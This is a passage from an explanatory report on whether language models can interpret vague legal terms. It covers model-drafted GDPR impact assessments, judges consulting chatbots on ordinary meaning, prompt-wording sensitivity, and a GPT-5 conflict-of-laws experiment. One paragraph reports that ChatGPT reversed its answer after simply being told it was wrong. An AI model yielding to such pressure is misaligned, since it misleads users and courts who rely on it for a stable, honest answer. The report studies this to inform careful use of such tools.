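- Mechanisms for showing compliance appeared less than half the time on average, although Article 35(7) itself mentions them.
- The risk that remains after the planned measures, the limits on how long to store data, and the identity of the organisations handling the data appeared in some models' drafts but not in others'.
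- Bücheler and colleagues also list people's rights over their data and data minimisation, the duty to collect no more than necessary, among the frequent omissions.

These rates are averages over all four prompts, so the omissions were probably worse when the prompt contained only the law.

### Longer prompts and broken passports

Prompts with more instructions, however, produced fewer passports in the required format. The passports had to follow the Asset Administration Shell, a standard format that lets different companies' software exchange product data. The share that met the format's basic specification fell from 98 per cent with the baseline prompt to 90 per cent with the low prompt, 60 per cent with the medium prompt and 5 per cent with the high prompt, which contained the full template. Only 13 of the 400 passports passed a complete technical check. Claude produced nine of these and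 Llama produced four.

Bücheler and colleagues don't establish why. The full template may have led the models to attempt a more elaborate structure, with more chances to make a mistake. The required facts were usually there, but another company's software might have been unable to read them. A validation program finds such errors immediately, and the firm can then have the model try again. No comparable program can detect an error in an employer's assessment of whether its software is proportionate.

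### Whose reading the checklist carries

A checklist can settle how a vague duty is read, because someone decides once what the duty covers and every draft follows that decision. Unlike a model's default reading, the decision is written down, so a lawyer can inspect it and object to it. But the 21 items come from Bücheler and colleagues, not from Article 35(7), and a different team could have chosen others.

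The completeness scores also depend on the choice of reference document, which combines two published templates. One comes from a 2022 report for Amsterdam's data protection commission on data collection in cities. The other comes from the UK data protection regulator's guidance on children's online services. That regulator enforces the UK's version of the GDPR and has no authority over the EU's. Both templates are sensible sources of good practice, but a high completeness score partly means that a draft resembles them. The high prompt also included instructions to cover several of the scored items, such as retention and remaining risk, so some improvement in completeness was to be expected.

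The one-line item on remaining risk depends on a choice between two readings of Article 36. The article requires an organisation to consult the authority if the assessment indicates that processing "would result in a high risk in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, this refers to the risk before any measures, so far more organisations would have to consult. Rijo gives the usual reading, that the duty applies when the risk is still high after measures. The recital quoted in the baseline prompt supports this reading by referring to risks that the organisation cannot mitigate. A model that fills in only "residual risk: low" applies the usual reading without mentioning the other one.

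In March 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft template that would serve as a more authoritative checklist. Its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment ('DPIA') Explainer* (2026) has about 50 numbered points. They cover most of what the models left out, including storage periods, people's rights and remaining risk, which suggests that Bücheler and colleagues' reading was not eccentric. The template is voluntary, but according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), every authority will take steps to adopt it after a public consultation, either as its only standard or as a model for national templates.

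The law firm Matheson notes that a proposed EU regulation could make the template mandatory. The proposal is called the Digital Omnibus, as is the separate one that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It was still under negotiation on 21 October, when the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position. If it passes in that form, the standard for which topics an assessment must cover would become much more like a rule.

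The EDPB's points also contain choices that Article 35(7) does not spell out, such as separating risks that exist even when everything works as designed from those caused by errors, accidents or attacks. The first kind includes the software unfairly ranking an applicant last, and the second includes an application leaking. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, warned in its response that business teams may find the distinction redundant. But without it, a checklist could easily produce an assessment that is mostly about security.

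### What a complete document can still get wrong

Even the EDPB's template leaves the hardest judgments open. Organisations fill in a retention period and justify it, but the template does not specify how long an employer may keep a rejected application. They also choose their own scale for likelihood and severity, and their own level of acceptable risk. The Brussels research group d.pia.lab asked the EDPB for more practical criteria on these points. Without them, a model that fills in the template has to set the threshold itself, as it does for "appropriate robustness".

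A Spanish case shows that an authority may reject a privacy assessment even if it has the right headings. In 2023 FC Barcelona asked its members to update their records online, using software that compared a scan of their face with their identity document. The club's risk analysis rated 14 of 17 risks as low and the other three as negligible. In March 2026 Spain's data protection authority fined the club €500,000 because, PPC Land reports, its papers did not become a valid assessment "by merely having the formal content". The club had listed photographs among the data but had not identified the biometric data taken from them. It had also assumed that it would compare faces and judged that plan proportionate without properly considering alternatives such as checking members in person.

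The authority punished the club for gaps as well as bad reasoning, holding that the papers "lacked essential elements", according to datenschutz notizen. Still, counting fields would not have revealed much of what the authority objected to. A language model asked to justify a system its user has already chosen could easily repeat the club's circular argument.

In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested the substance of models' risk judgments more directly. They took 73 privacy assessments published by United States federal agencies, removed the agencies' analysis and asked five models to list up to ten risks for each system based on its description. GPT-5.5 then checked which of the agencies' 451 documented risks the models had found.

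Qwen2.5 7B, the most consistent model in the Purdue experiment, did worst. Without instructions to reason step by step, it found only 17 per cent of the documented risks in the average assessment. Its F1 score was 0.21, hardly better than the 0.19 from submitting the agency's real analysis of a different, randomly chosen system. GPT-5.4 mini did best, with an F1 of 0.40 when told to reason step by step.

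Together, the models missed 31 per cent of the documented risks about security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91 per cent of those about people being unable to see, correct or challenge the information an agency held about them. The Purdue drafts similarly omitted people's rights. A checklist item on rights would make a model address the subject, though it might still overlook the particular obstacle a rejected applicant would face.

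These results probably understate what the best current models can do, since four of the five models tested were small open models and the fifth was a reduced version of GPT-5.4. As in AIReg-Bench, a model could also lose points for reporting a real problem that was missing from the reference answers.

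## Ordinary meaning in United States courts

When a statute or contract does not define a word, American judges usually give it the meaning an ordinary reader would, unless the context points to a technical sense. They do this partly out of fairness, since people have to follow rules as they understand them. This ordinary meaning doctrine is central to textualism, the view that judges should interpret a law according to its text. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, report that the Supreme Court now applies some version of textualism in nearly every case about a statute.

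On this view, what a word means is partly a question of fact. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested at a hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English would probably be the most useful way to settle it. Courts seldom have the time or money for that, so judges rely on their own sense of the language, dictionaries, rules of thumb about grammar and, more recently, searches of large collections of text. These methods leave a judge a lot of freedom. Dictionaries differ, so a judge can cite whichever supports the preferred result, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their reading.

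A language model seems to offer a way to learn how ordinary people understand a term without surveying them. Its training data includes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, much of it written by people who were not thinking about law.

### "Landscaping", "physically restrained" and a dog in a hot car

*James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024), an appeal court opinion, describes an insurance dispute over the word "landscaping". Snell, a landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard by digging a pit, building a concrete wall to hold back the soil and covering the edges with wood. A girl later hurt her face, allegedly on the wooden edge, and her family made a claim. Snell's policy covered "landscaping", but his insurer refused to defend him because it did not consider the trampoline to be landscaping. The trial court consulted dictionaries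 and agreed with the insurer.

Kevin Newsom, one of the three appeal judges, described his long struggle with the word "landscaping" in a separate opinion, reprinted in *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024). The dictionaries did not supply a clear test. Requiring plants would exclude garden paths, and requiring an improvement in the yard's appearance would exclude regrading the ground to keep a basement dry. Newsom thought the trampoline in the photographs did not look like landscaping, but he could not explain why.

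A law clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer covered changes made for "aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths, fences and water features. Asked directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT replied that it could be. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave a less definite answer to the second question.

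These answers did not decide the case, because Snell had stated in the insurance application that the business did not install recreational equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. Snell lost on that ground. Newsom wrote separately to propose that judges consider models alongside dictionaries. He thought models were best at showing how people use a word, and advised against having them apply it to particular facts. He conceded that the question about the trampoline may have been a mistake.

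Newsom returned to the idea later in 2024, in the case of Joseph Deleon, who had robbed a shop in about a minute, pointing a gun at the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" somebody. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what the phrase means ten times each, after noticing that Claude's wording changed between answers. Waldon and colleagues recount that nearly all 30 answers involved touching the person or using an object such as handcuffs. A cashier who stands still because of a gun fits that description poorly, so that reading would probably have helped Deleon. But the judges had to follow the court's earlier rulings, which treated such conduct as physical restraint.

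Judge Joshua Deahl used ChatGPT as evidence of common knowledge, rather than of what a word means, in *Ross v. United States* (2025), an animal-cruelty case about a dog left in a hot car. The majority of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because it found too little evidence that the dog had suffered. Deahl dissented, arguing that everyone knows how dangerous a hot car is for a dog, and cited ChatGPT's answer that such conditions are harmful. A survey could test whether people know about this danger, but it could not show whether this dog suffered.

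### The case for asking a model

Two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, named the practice in *Generative Interpretation* (2023). In one of their examples, a fertiliser company's burglary policy required visible marks of a break-in, to exclude thefts by the company's own staff. The insurer refused to pay because the thieves had left tyre marks but no tool marks. A survey could show whether ordinary buyers would read the policy as the insurer did, but few parties can afford one for every disputed clause. A language model's answer costs almost nothing, and the policyholder can get one as easily as the insurer can.

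Supporters also argue that a model is easier to check than a dictionary. Dictionary editors decide which senses to include and in what order, and judges rarely explain why they chose one definition over another. Newsom published his questions and the answers, so anyone could put the same questions to the same chatbot. A model can also use the sentence around a word, for example to tell a baseball bat from the animal. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a model only has to be harder to misuse than the existing tools, which are easy to misuse because a judge can choose among many dictionaries. They do not claim that models are always right.

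In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that nobody can check whether a language model's answers about legal meaning are correct, because there is no accessible ground truth to test them against. They also find that Arbel and Hoffman's early results depended heavily on small choices in how to run the models.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) responded with an experiment in which the correct answers were known. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts, typically one stating what should happen if a certain event occurred. Then they described such an event and asked people and models to predict the hidden term. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time. Several language models, which saw only the rest of the contract,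 were right 88 per cent of the time. Different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer.

A model's training data might have included these contracts, or the model might be relying on what such contracts usually contain. Arbel and Hoffman therefore changed individual terms, and the predictions moved in the direction the new terms implied, which would be unlikely if the models were only repeating text from their training data. They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one third from the contract's wording. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, accuracy fell to around 60 per cent, which was still higher than that of every group of people.

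This is the best evidence so far that a model can extract more from a legal text than a lawyer does. However, it concerns what two parties agreed to, not how the public uses a word. The lower figure also matters in court, because a party that negotiated an unusual deal would lose if a judge accepted a prediction based on usual ones.

### How much the wording of the question matters

Openness is an advantage only if the same question produces the same answer. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, whose tests Waldon and colleagues describe, put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. It answered yes 68 times. In 18 answers it said the trampoline could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and in 14 it said the trampoline could be if certain conditions were met. None was a flat no, so the answers varied less than the three categories suggest. But an insurer could accurately quote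 one of the 32 qualified answers, and Snell could accurately quote one of the 68 yes answers.

Lee and Egbert also told ChatGPT that its answer was wrong. It reversed its answer, and when they repeated the original question, it replied that landscaping typically does not include such a trampoline. No judge would openly argue with a chatbot in an opinion, so Waldon and colleagues looked for changes to the questions that a careful judge might make without noticing. They used Ministral-8B, a small open model from Mistral, with a low temperature and a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce each answer. Slight changes to Newsom's questions produced opposite answers. They chose the changes for that purpose and tried only two legal terms, so their test shows that the answers can be manipulated, but not how often a judge would reverse them by accident.

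Jonathan Choi tested the effect of wording on a much larger scale, using five contract disputes that Arbel and Hoffman had discussed. Claude 3.5 wrote 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute, and Choi compared the probabilities that various models gave to the two possible answers. The judgments were highly sensitive to phrasing, the choice of model and the method of turning a model's output into a verdict. Some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, as Purushothama and colleagues point out, so a different answer is not always an error.

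Their own experiment avoids this problem because its nine wordings all had the same content. The models still almost never gave the same verdict on all nine. Llama-70B's rate of finding the loss covered shifted by more than 40 percentage points depending on whether the question asked it to agree that the policyholder was covered or that the policyholder was not. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the overall figures suggest, giving the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes, though on all nine in only five.

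Publishing the prompt does not solve this, because a lawyer can try nine wordings and show the court only the one that produced the desired answer, and the published exchange will still look complete. The remedy is to require several wordings and several models, and Waldon and colleagues recommend both.

Newer models are harder to sway. Purushothama and colleagues report that in a follow-up study by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning turned on was fairly robust to changes in the question. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on how models handle statements about language, also concludes that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that three models from 2024 contradicted themselves on identical questions, but their finding is less relevant here because those models had to decide who should win a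 whole appeal, which involves far more than the meaning of a word.

If models' answers keep becoming more stable, the objection about wording will be much weaker, but a stable answer will still be poor evidence of ordinary meaning if ordinary people disagree with it.

### Comparing models with the public

Purushothama and colleagues could test this because an earlier study had asked more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States about the same 138 insurance disputes. About 30 people judged each dispute and answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Purushothama and colleagues checked whether a model leaned more strongly towards "covered" when more people thought the loss was covered.

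They measured the match with R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a straight-line fit to the model's answers explains. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit. With the plain yes/no question, GPT-4 reached 0.60 and the instruction-trained Llama-70B reached 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.5 with any wording, and for some wordings the correlation was negative.

The published results for GPT-4 also show how much a confident answer can hide. The fitted line is approximately

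$$\text{share of people answering "covered"} = 0.565 + 0.26\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the probability GPT-4 gives to "covered" minus the probability it gives to "not covered". If GPT-4 puts all its probability on "covered", Δ is 1 and the line predicts that about 83 per cent of people agree. If it puts everything on "not covered", Δ is −1, but the line still predicts that about 30 per cent of people consider the loss covered. A judge who sees only "no" would not learn that nearly a third of ordinary readers might say yes. Repeating the question, as Newsom did, wouldn't reveal this either, since 30 answers from three models are not the answers of 30 speakers.

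GPT-4 matched the majority of people in 83 per cent of the disputes when the researchers used the best cut-off to turn its probabilities into verdicts. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 per cent. The researchers chose the cut-off using the people's answers, which a judge would not have, so the 83 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well GPT-4 would do for a judge.

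One of the errors concerns Belinda, a sculptor who fills an upstairs bathtub with paint. The tub cracks, and paint seeps through the floor and damages the walls. Belinda's policy covers damage from water that suddenly escapes from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe or broken appliance. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17 per cent of people thought the loss was covered. Many of them may have reasoned that paint is not water. The researchers had added an instruction to the original scenario, asking the models to consider how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub does seem to be one. GPT-4 may therefore have interpreted the phrase correctly but missed the rest of the policy. A judge who asks a model about one disputed phrase could cause the same mistake.

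Eric Martínez drew a more favourable conclusion from similar results. In his experiment, based on real American cases, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 per cent of the questions, and on 83 per cent of those with a clear majority. He concluded that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues answer that a judge should not trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning when it is.

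Martínez's comparison is fairer for deciding whether models should assist judges, because the alternative is a judge's own intuition, which is also often wrong. But agreement with the majority is least informative when the public is almost evenly divided, and courts most need help in those disputes. The newest results leave the question open. In the study by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5's answers were stable but still did not match people's closely. *Speaking of Language* finds some correlation for leading models but notes that they still sometimes give implausible yes/no answers.

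### Whose usage a model reports

Newsom's main argument for models was that their training data range from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, and so reflect how ordinary people talk. He acknowledged that the data omit speech that never reaches the internet. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, recounts Newsom's example of "toboggan", which means a knitted cap in some regions, although ChatGPT's definition mentioned only the sled. Two people from such a region could easily mean the cap when they use the word in a contract.

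Waldon and colleagues make the more basic objection that even the text that does reach the internet includes computer code and material written by earlier models. Later instruction and preference training uses examples that nobody wrote in everyday life, and these can teach models mistakes about language. In a public Nvidia dataset of rated answers, a model asked for words that rhyme with "flung" offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung". Only "stung" rhymes, but the annotators gave the answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness.

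Asking a model about a word may not reveal what it learned from how people use the word. Waldon and colleagues cite a study by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, which found that models generally assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, but can contradict this when asked whether the sentence is good English. Similarly, a model might rarely use "landscaping" for recreational equipment in its own sentences and still answer that a trampoline counts as landscaping. That would fit Purushothama and colleagues' suspicion that models rely more on commentary about words than on their use.

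Waldon and colleagues found their faulty examples in two public datasets and did not measure how such examples change answers about ordinary meaning. Later training does appear to change the answers, but irregularly. Choi found that the effect depended on both the question and the model family, which fits the erratic effect of instruction training in the insurance disputes. Such shifts seem unlikely to reflect how Americans speak.

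An answer about "landscaping" therefore reflects the public's usage only if the people who write online share that usage and the developer's later training leaves it intact. Both conditions often hold for common words, which would explain why GPT-4 matches most people most of the time. When either condition fails, the answer reflects the usage of whoever wrote about the word or rated the model's answers. Lee and Egbert warn that many of OpenAI's raters may live outside the United States. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the wider problem as a shift in the power to settle meaning, from officials who must justify their interpretations in public to the companies that design and deploy models. A litigant can appeal Newsom's reading of a word but has no comparable procedure for challenging the ratings that shaped ChatGPT's reading.

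### From "landscaping" to "appropriate"

A compliance officer who asks whether software is "appropriately" robust faces a different problem from Newsom's. English speakers largely agree on what "appropriate" means, and a model can define it as "suitable for the purpose" with little risk of error. That definition does not help the officer decide whether 86 per cent accuracy on misspelt job applications is suitable, which requires weighing the harm to applicants, the cost of improvement and the alternatives. A poll of 100 ordinary speakers would collect their judgments on that question, but the doctrine of ordinary meaning gives those judgments no authority, because it relies on the public for how words are used, not for engineering thresholds. The EU AI Act is also equally authentic in 24 languages, so English usage alone could not settle its meaning.

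Some words in technical laws are closer to "landscaping", and a model's sense of common usage may help in interpreting them. Others, such as "accuracy", have both a technical and an everyday sense, which a model trained on general text could mix up. But nearly all the difficulty with "appropriate" lies in applying it to facts, and Newsom advised against using models for that.

Models' success at filling gaps in contracts does not transfer easily to statutes either. Arbel and Hoffman suggest their method might extend to statutes, but they limit their argument to cases in which the parties did not deliberately disagree. Legislators often choose a vague word because they disagree, and then there is no unstated term to recover. A model asked to supply one would probably rely on common practice, as the contract models mostly did. For the job-application software, that could mean the loss of accuracy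 that vendors commonly accept. That information is useful, but a regulator may have adopted the standard because common practice was not good enough.

The findings about method apply fully, because they do not depend on what kind of word is in dispute. A firm can find a favourable wording as easily as a litigant can, and has less reason to disclose the others, since no opposing lawyer will test its prompt. The checklist that Waldon and colleagues wrote for judges would therefore suit a compliance department. Its steps are to use open models where possible, record the settings, vary both the model and the prompt, verify specific claims and consult experts.

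They also propose a use that does not require the model to have good judgment. A judge can ask it for arguments about the disputed term that the parties may have overlooked, rather than for a verdict, and then assess those arguments independently. The compliance officer could likewise ask for the strongest cases for and against accepting a drop from 91 to 86 per cent. One answer might include the point that applicants with dyslexia would bear most of the loss, which the officer could not learn from the test results alone. The officer would still have to decide how much that matters.

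## A rule and a standard put to GPT-5 and to federal judges

Newsom advised judges against having a language model apply a legal term to the facts of a case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-5 do this, once with a rule and once with a standard. They compared its decisions with those of 61 US federal judges who had decided the same case in Klerman and Spamann's (2024) *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. GPT-5 always gave the answer defined as correct, while the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. Whether this makes GPT-5 the better judge depends on how much freedom the standard allowed, and Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one correct answer.

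### One accident and two ways to choose the law

In the invented case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car driven by a friend, Gary Rodgers. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies, and Parker would be awarded $500,000 less under Kansas law.

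The accident happens in Kansas or Nebraska, and both friends live in the other state. Rodgers then moves to Wyoming or South Dakota, where Parker sues. The court there uses its own state's method to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law.

Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard instead, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. The standard comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law written by a private body of legal experts. Judges applying it consider where the injury and the careless conduct took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred.

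The standard is vague, but the experiment needed a correct answer. According to a comment in the Restatement, if both parties live in the same state, that state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship for questions of damages. South Dakota's highest court had applied the law of the shared home state in two earlier cases. Klerman and Spamann therefore treated that law as the correct answer.

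They varied the court, the location of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy, with two options for each, making eight versions. They shifted sympathy by changing details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer. Spamann and Klerman (2023), summarising the experiment for the blog *Conflict of Laws*, wrote that critics had predicted open-ended standards would let judges favour one side, especially plaintiffs.

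Each judge received one version and had 50 minutes to decide it. The materials included a previous judge's findings, a written argument from each side and the full text of every authority either side cited. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same materials in a single prompt and ran each version 25 times, for a total of 200 decisions.

### What the judges and the models decided

The table combines the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions:

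| Court | Place of accident | Shared home | Answer defined as correct | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

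The judges reached the correct answer in 10 of 13 cases (77 per cent) under the rule and 22 of 48 (46 per cent) under the standard. The difference is uncertain because the Wyoming group had only 13 judges. Klerman and Spamann described the evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do as "stronger" in a 2021 working paper, but as weak at best in the published article.

Sympathy for one party had no clear effect on the judges or on GPT-5. The cap seems to have mattered more. When the correct answer gave Parker full compensation, 23 of 33 judges chose it, but only 9 of 28 did when it imposed the cap. Spamann and Klerman noted that judges under the South Dakota standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident instead. Of the 48 judges, 26 did so, but 33 chose Nebraska law, so a reluctance to apply the cap fits the figures somewhat better.

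Many of the judges also made a plain mistake. Of the 26 judges in the South Dakota group who gave the wrong answer, 14 reasoned that Parker and Rodgers lived in different states. That was true at the time of the lawsuit, but the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. GPT-5 never made this mistake.

Other models varied widely:

| Model | Answers defined as correct | Better under the rule or the standard? |
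|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Rule |
| o4-mini | 79% | No clear difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Rule |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No clear difference |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Standard |

Posner and Saran found that the newest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, followed the law most closely. The two models that scored 50 per cent were older and were not reasoning models, but neither was GPT-4o, which scored 90 per cent.

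GPT-4o's errors resembled the judges'. All 21 occurred under the South Dakota standard, in versions where the correct answer imposed the cap. In 12 of them GPT-4o made the same mistake about where the parties lived. In seven it mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing Nebraska law. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned that reason.

Posner and Saran also checked whether GPT-5 scored perfectly because it had read the original study in training and remembered the answers. However, the model could not identify the source of the materials, and several times wrongly credited them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The result did not change when they told the model that it was in an experiment and which facts the researchers had varied.

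### Formalism and realism

Legal scholars would call GPT-5's behaviour formalist. A formalist judge decides from legal materials alone, such as statutes and precedents, even when the result seems unfair. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to morality, policy and their sense of justice, whatever they write in their opinions. Many realists think this is partly good, because it lets judges avoid results that lawmakers did not foresee or the public would not accept.

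Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, found similar formalism in an older model. They repeated an experiment from *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), in which federal judges decided an appeal by a man convicted of aiding war crimes. The experiment varied whether he was remorseful and whether an earlier ruling, which the judges were free to reject, supported the conviction. The defendant's character influenced the judges, but the earlier ruling did not. The opposite was true of law students in a later experiment, and GPT-4o behaved like the students. When the defendant was remorseful and the ruling supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, compared with 40 per cent of the judges. Asked to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction but added policy arguments. The defendant's character did influence some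 newer models, though in most reruns the models remained closer to the students than to the judges.

Posner and Saran suspect that models have learned the "official story" of judging. Judges present their decisions as applications of the law, so the opinions used to train models contain those reasons but not whatever else influenced the judges. This hypothesis would explain why a realist prompt changed GPT-4o's arguments but not its verdict. It does not explain why models trained on similar texts scored from 50 to 100 per cent in the accident case.

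Real criminal cases can help show whether newer models are still formalist. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 128 cases. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed alternatives. One applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the other relied on legal grounds that the record did not support. The models' outcomes were closest to the court's in 84 to 94 per cent of cases. Of their 53 misses, 39 were closest to the rigid alternative. The three open-weight models (which anyone can download) missed more often, and their misses were mostly closest to the alternative with unsupported grounds. So not all language models are formalist, but the strongest ones seem to lean that way when their outcomes differ from the court's.

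### Following a standard or turning it into a rule

GPT-5's results under the South Dakota standard have two plausible interpretations. One is that it followed the law more faithfully than the judges. Its written reasons support this. In one version, it cited the Restatement's comment and both South Dakota precedents, explained why Rodgers's later move made no difference, and distinguished a Hawaii case that supported the opposite result, as a careful lawyer could have done. Also, 14 of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer had misread the test, so not all the departures were wise uses of discretion.

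The other interpretation is that GPT-5 replaced the standard with a rule that the law of the shared home state always applies. Posner and Saran give good reasons to think South Dakota law has no such rule. Under the comment, the shared home is only "likely" to be decisive, and the Restatement, the cases and the commentary allow a court to depart from that state's law for various reasons, including a view about which state has the better law. Even Klerman and Spamann, who treated the shared home state's law as the correct answer, acknowledged that the standard's open wording leaves room for a judge who does not want to apply it.

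One of the judges used that discretion to choose Kansas law. The judge noted that the accident, the car rental and Parker's long treatment all took place in Kansas, and considered the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran are not sure this was wrong. The judge also suggested, contrary to the case materials, that Rodgers had lived in Nebraska only because of a prison sentence. But the main argument weighs each state's connections to the case, as the standard requires.

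Of the judges who departed from the expected answer, 14 misread the test and 12 did not. If all 12 were using discretion that the standard gave them, 34 of the 48 judges (71 per cent) decided lawfully. That is close to the 77 per cent under the Wyoming rule, and most of the apparent difference between rule and standard disappears. The true figure is probably lower, because a few of the 12 may have made other mistakes.

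The experiment can't distinguish between the two interpretations, because a faithful judge and a rule-follower would give the same answers. A judge who weighed the connections and found the shared home most important should decide the same way whenever the facts are the same. A better test would gradually strengthen the connections to the other state. For example, the friends might have moved to their home state only a week before the accident, or have worked together for years in the state where it happened. A model applying the standard should change its answer at some point, though lawyers might disagree about where, while one that had turned the standard into a rule never would.

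Klerman and Spamann recognised another weakness in the design. Wyoming's rule favours the law of the place of the accident and South Dakota's standard favours the law of the shared home, so they differ in substance as well as in form. A judge who believes that the place of the accident should decide would seem to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota, whatever that judge thinks of rules and standards. To isolate the effect of form, researchers would have to compare a rule and a standard that favour the same law, for instance the South Dakota standard and a strict rule that the law of the shared home always applies.

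Rules do not remove all discretion either. Two of the Wyoming judges avoided the Kansas cap by invoking a "public policy exception" to the place-of-accident rule. Judges have long done this kind of thing. *What a Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws Can Do* recounts that they looked for ways around the odd results of older rules of this kind.

The judges took part in the experiment in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional, which could give realists some support, since the judges who had been reluctant to apply it were apparently not alone in thinking it unjust. But the cap was still valid law in the experiment, and Rodgers could fairly have complained if he owed an extra half a million dollars because a judge disliked it. I think the formalist has the better argument about the cap, which is a precise rule. The formalist argument is weaker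 for the South Dakota standard, because that law requires judges to use their judgment.

### Uniform answers and the authorised reading

Turning a standard into a rule can be reasonable. Courts often do it as precedents accumulate, and parties benefit because they can predict the result. Coenen's *Rules against rulification* distinguishes US Supreme Court standards that lower courts may develop into specific rules from those that the Court forbids them to develop in this way. In both cases, a court with authority decides how much discretion remains. GPT-5 has no such authority, so even a sensible rule that it applies consistently is only a proposal about what the standard means.

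GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer in every South Dakota case and the wrong one in every Wyoming case, because it always chose the law of the shared home. Posner and Saran suggest that it treated this as right whatever the governing law required. Its consistency therefore doesn't show that it understood the standard, though someone who tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found a perfect record and concluded that it did.

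GPT-5 was run 200 times, but Posner and Saran accept the objection that repeated runs are more like asking one person many times than asking many people. Each of the 61 judges decided once, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them would have changed their answer on a second reading. If 48 judges working separately had all chosen the shared home, that would have been some evidence of how courts read the standard, whereas the same answer in 100 runs of GPT-5 is evidence only of how GPT-5 reads it. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement adds less evidence than a second judge's would, since the two models may have learned the same textbook reading from similar sources.

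The uniformity may also depend on the case. Models from 2024 gave contradictory answers to identical questions from split appeals. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) found that more persuasive advocates typically won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on 15 such appeals. In the accident case, however, the prompt contained two precedents from the state's highest court that favoured one answer. A model asked about "appropriate" robustness would have no such ruling to follow, even if it passed the job-application software in all 200 runs.

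In close cases, Posner would rather have a person decide, even if the person decides no better than a model. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), he said he wanted "a human to flip the coin" because people could then argue about the result. He added that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Realists say the same of judges, but a litigant can at least appeal a judge's decision.

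## Undefined terms left to a model by public bodies: school books, humanities grants and veterans' contracts

Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on an invented car accident case, but American officials have used a model's answers in three real cases, to help decide which school books to remove, which research grants to cancel and which contracts to consider ending. Each time, the model had to apply a legal or political term that the prompt did not define.

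### Sex acts in Iowa's school libraries

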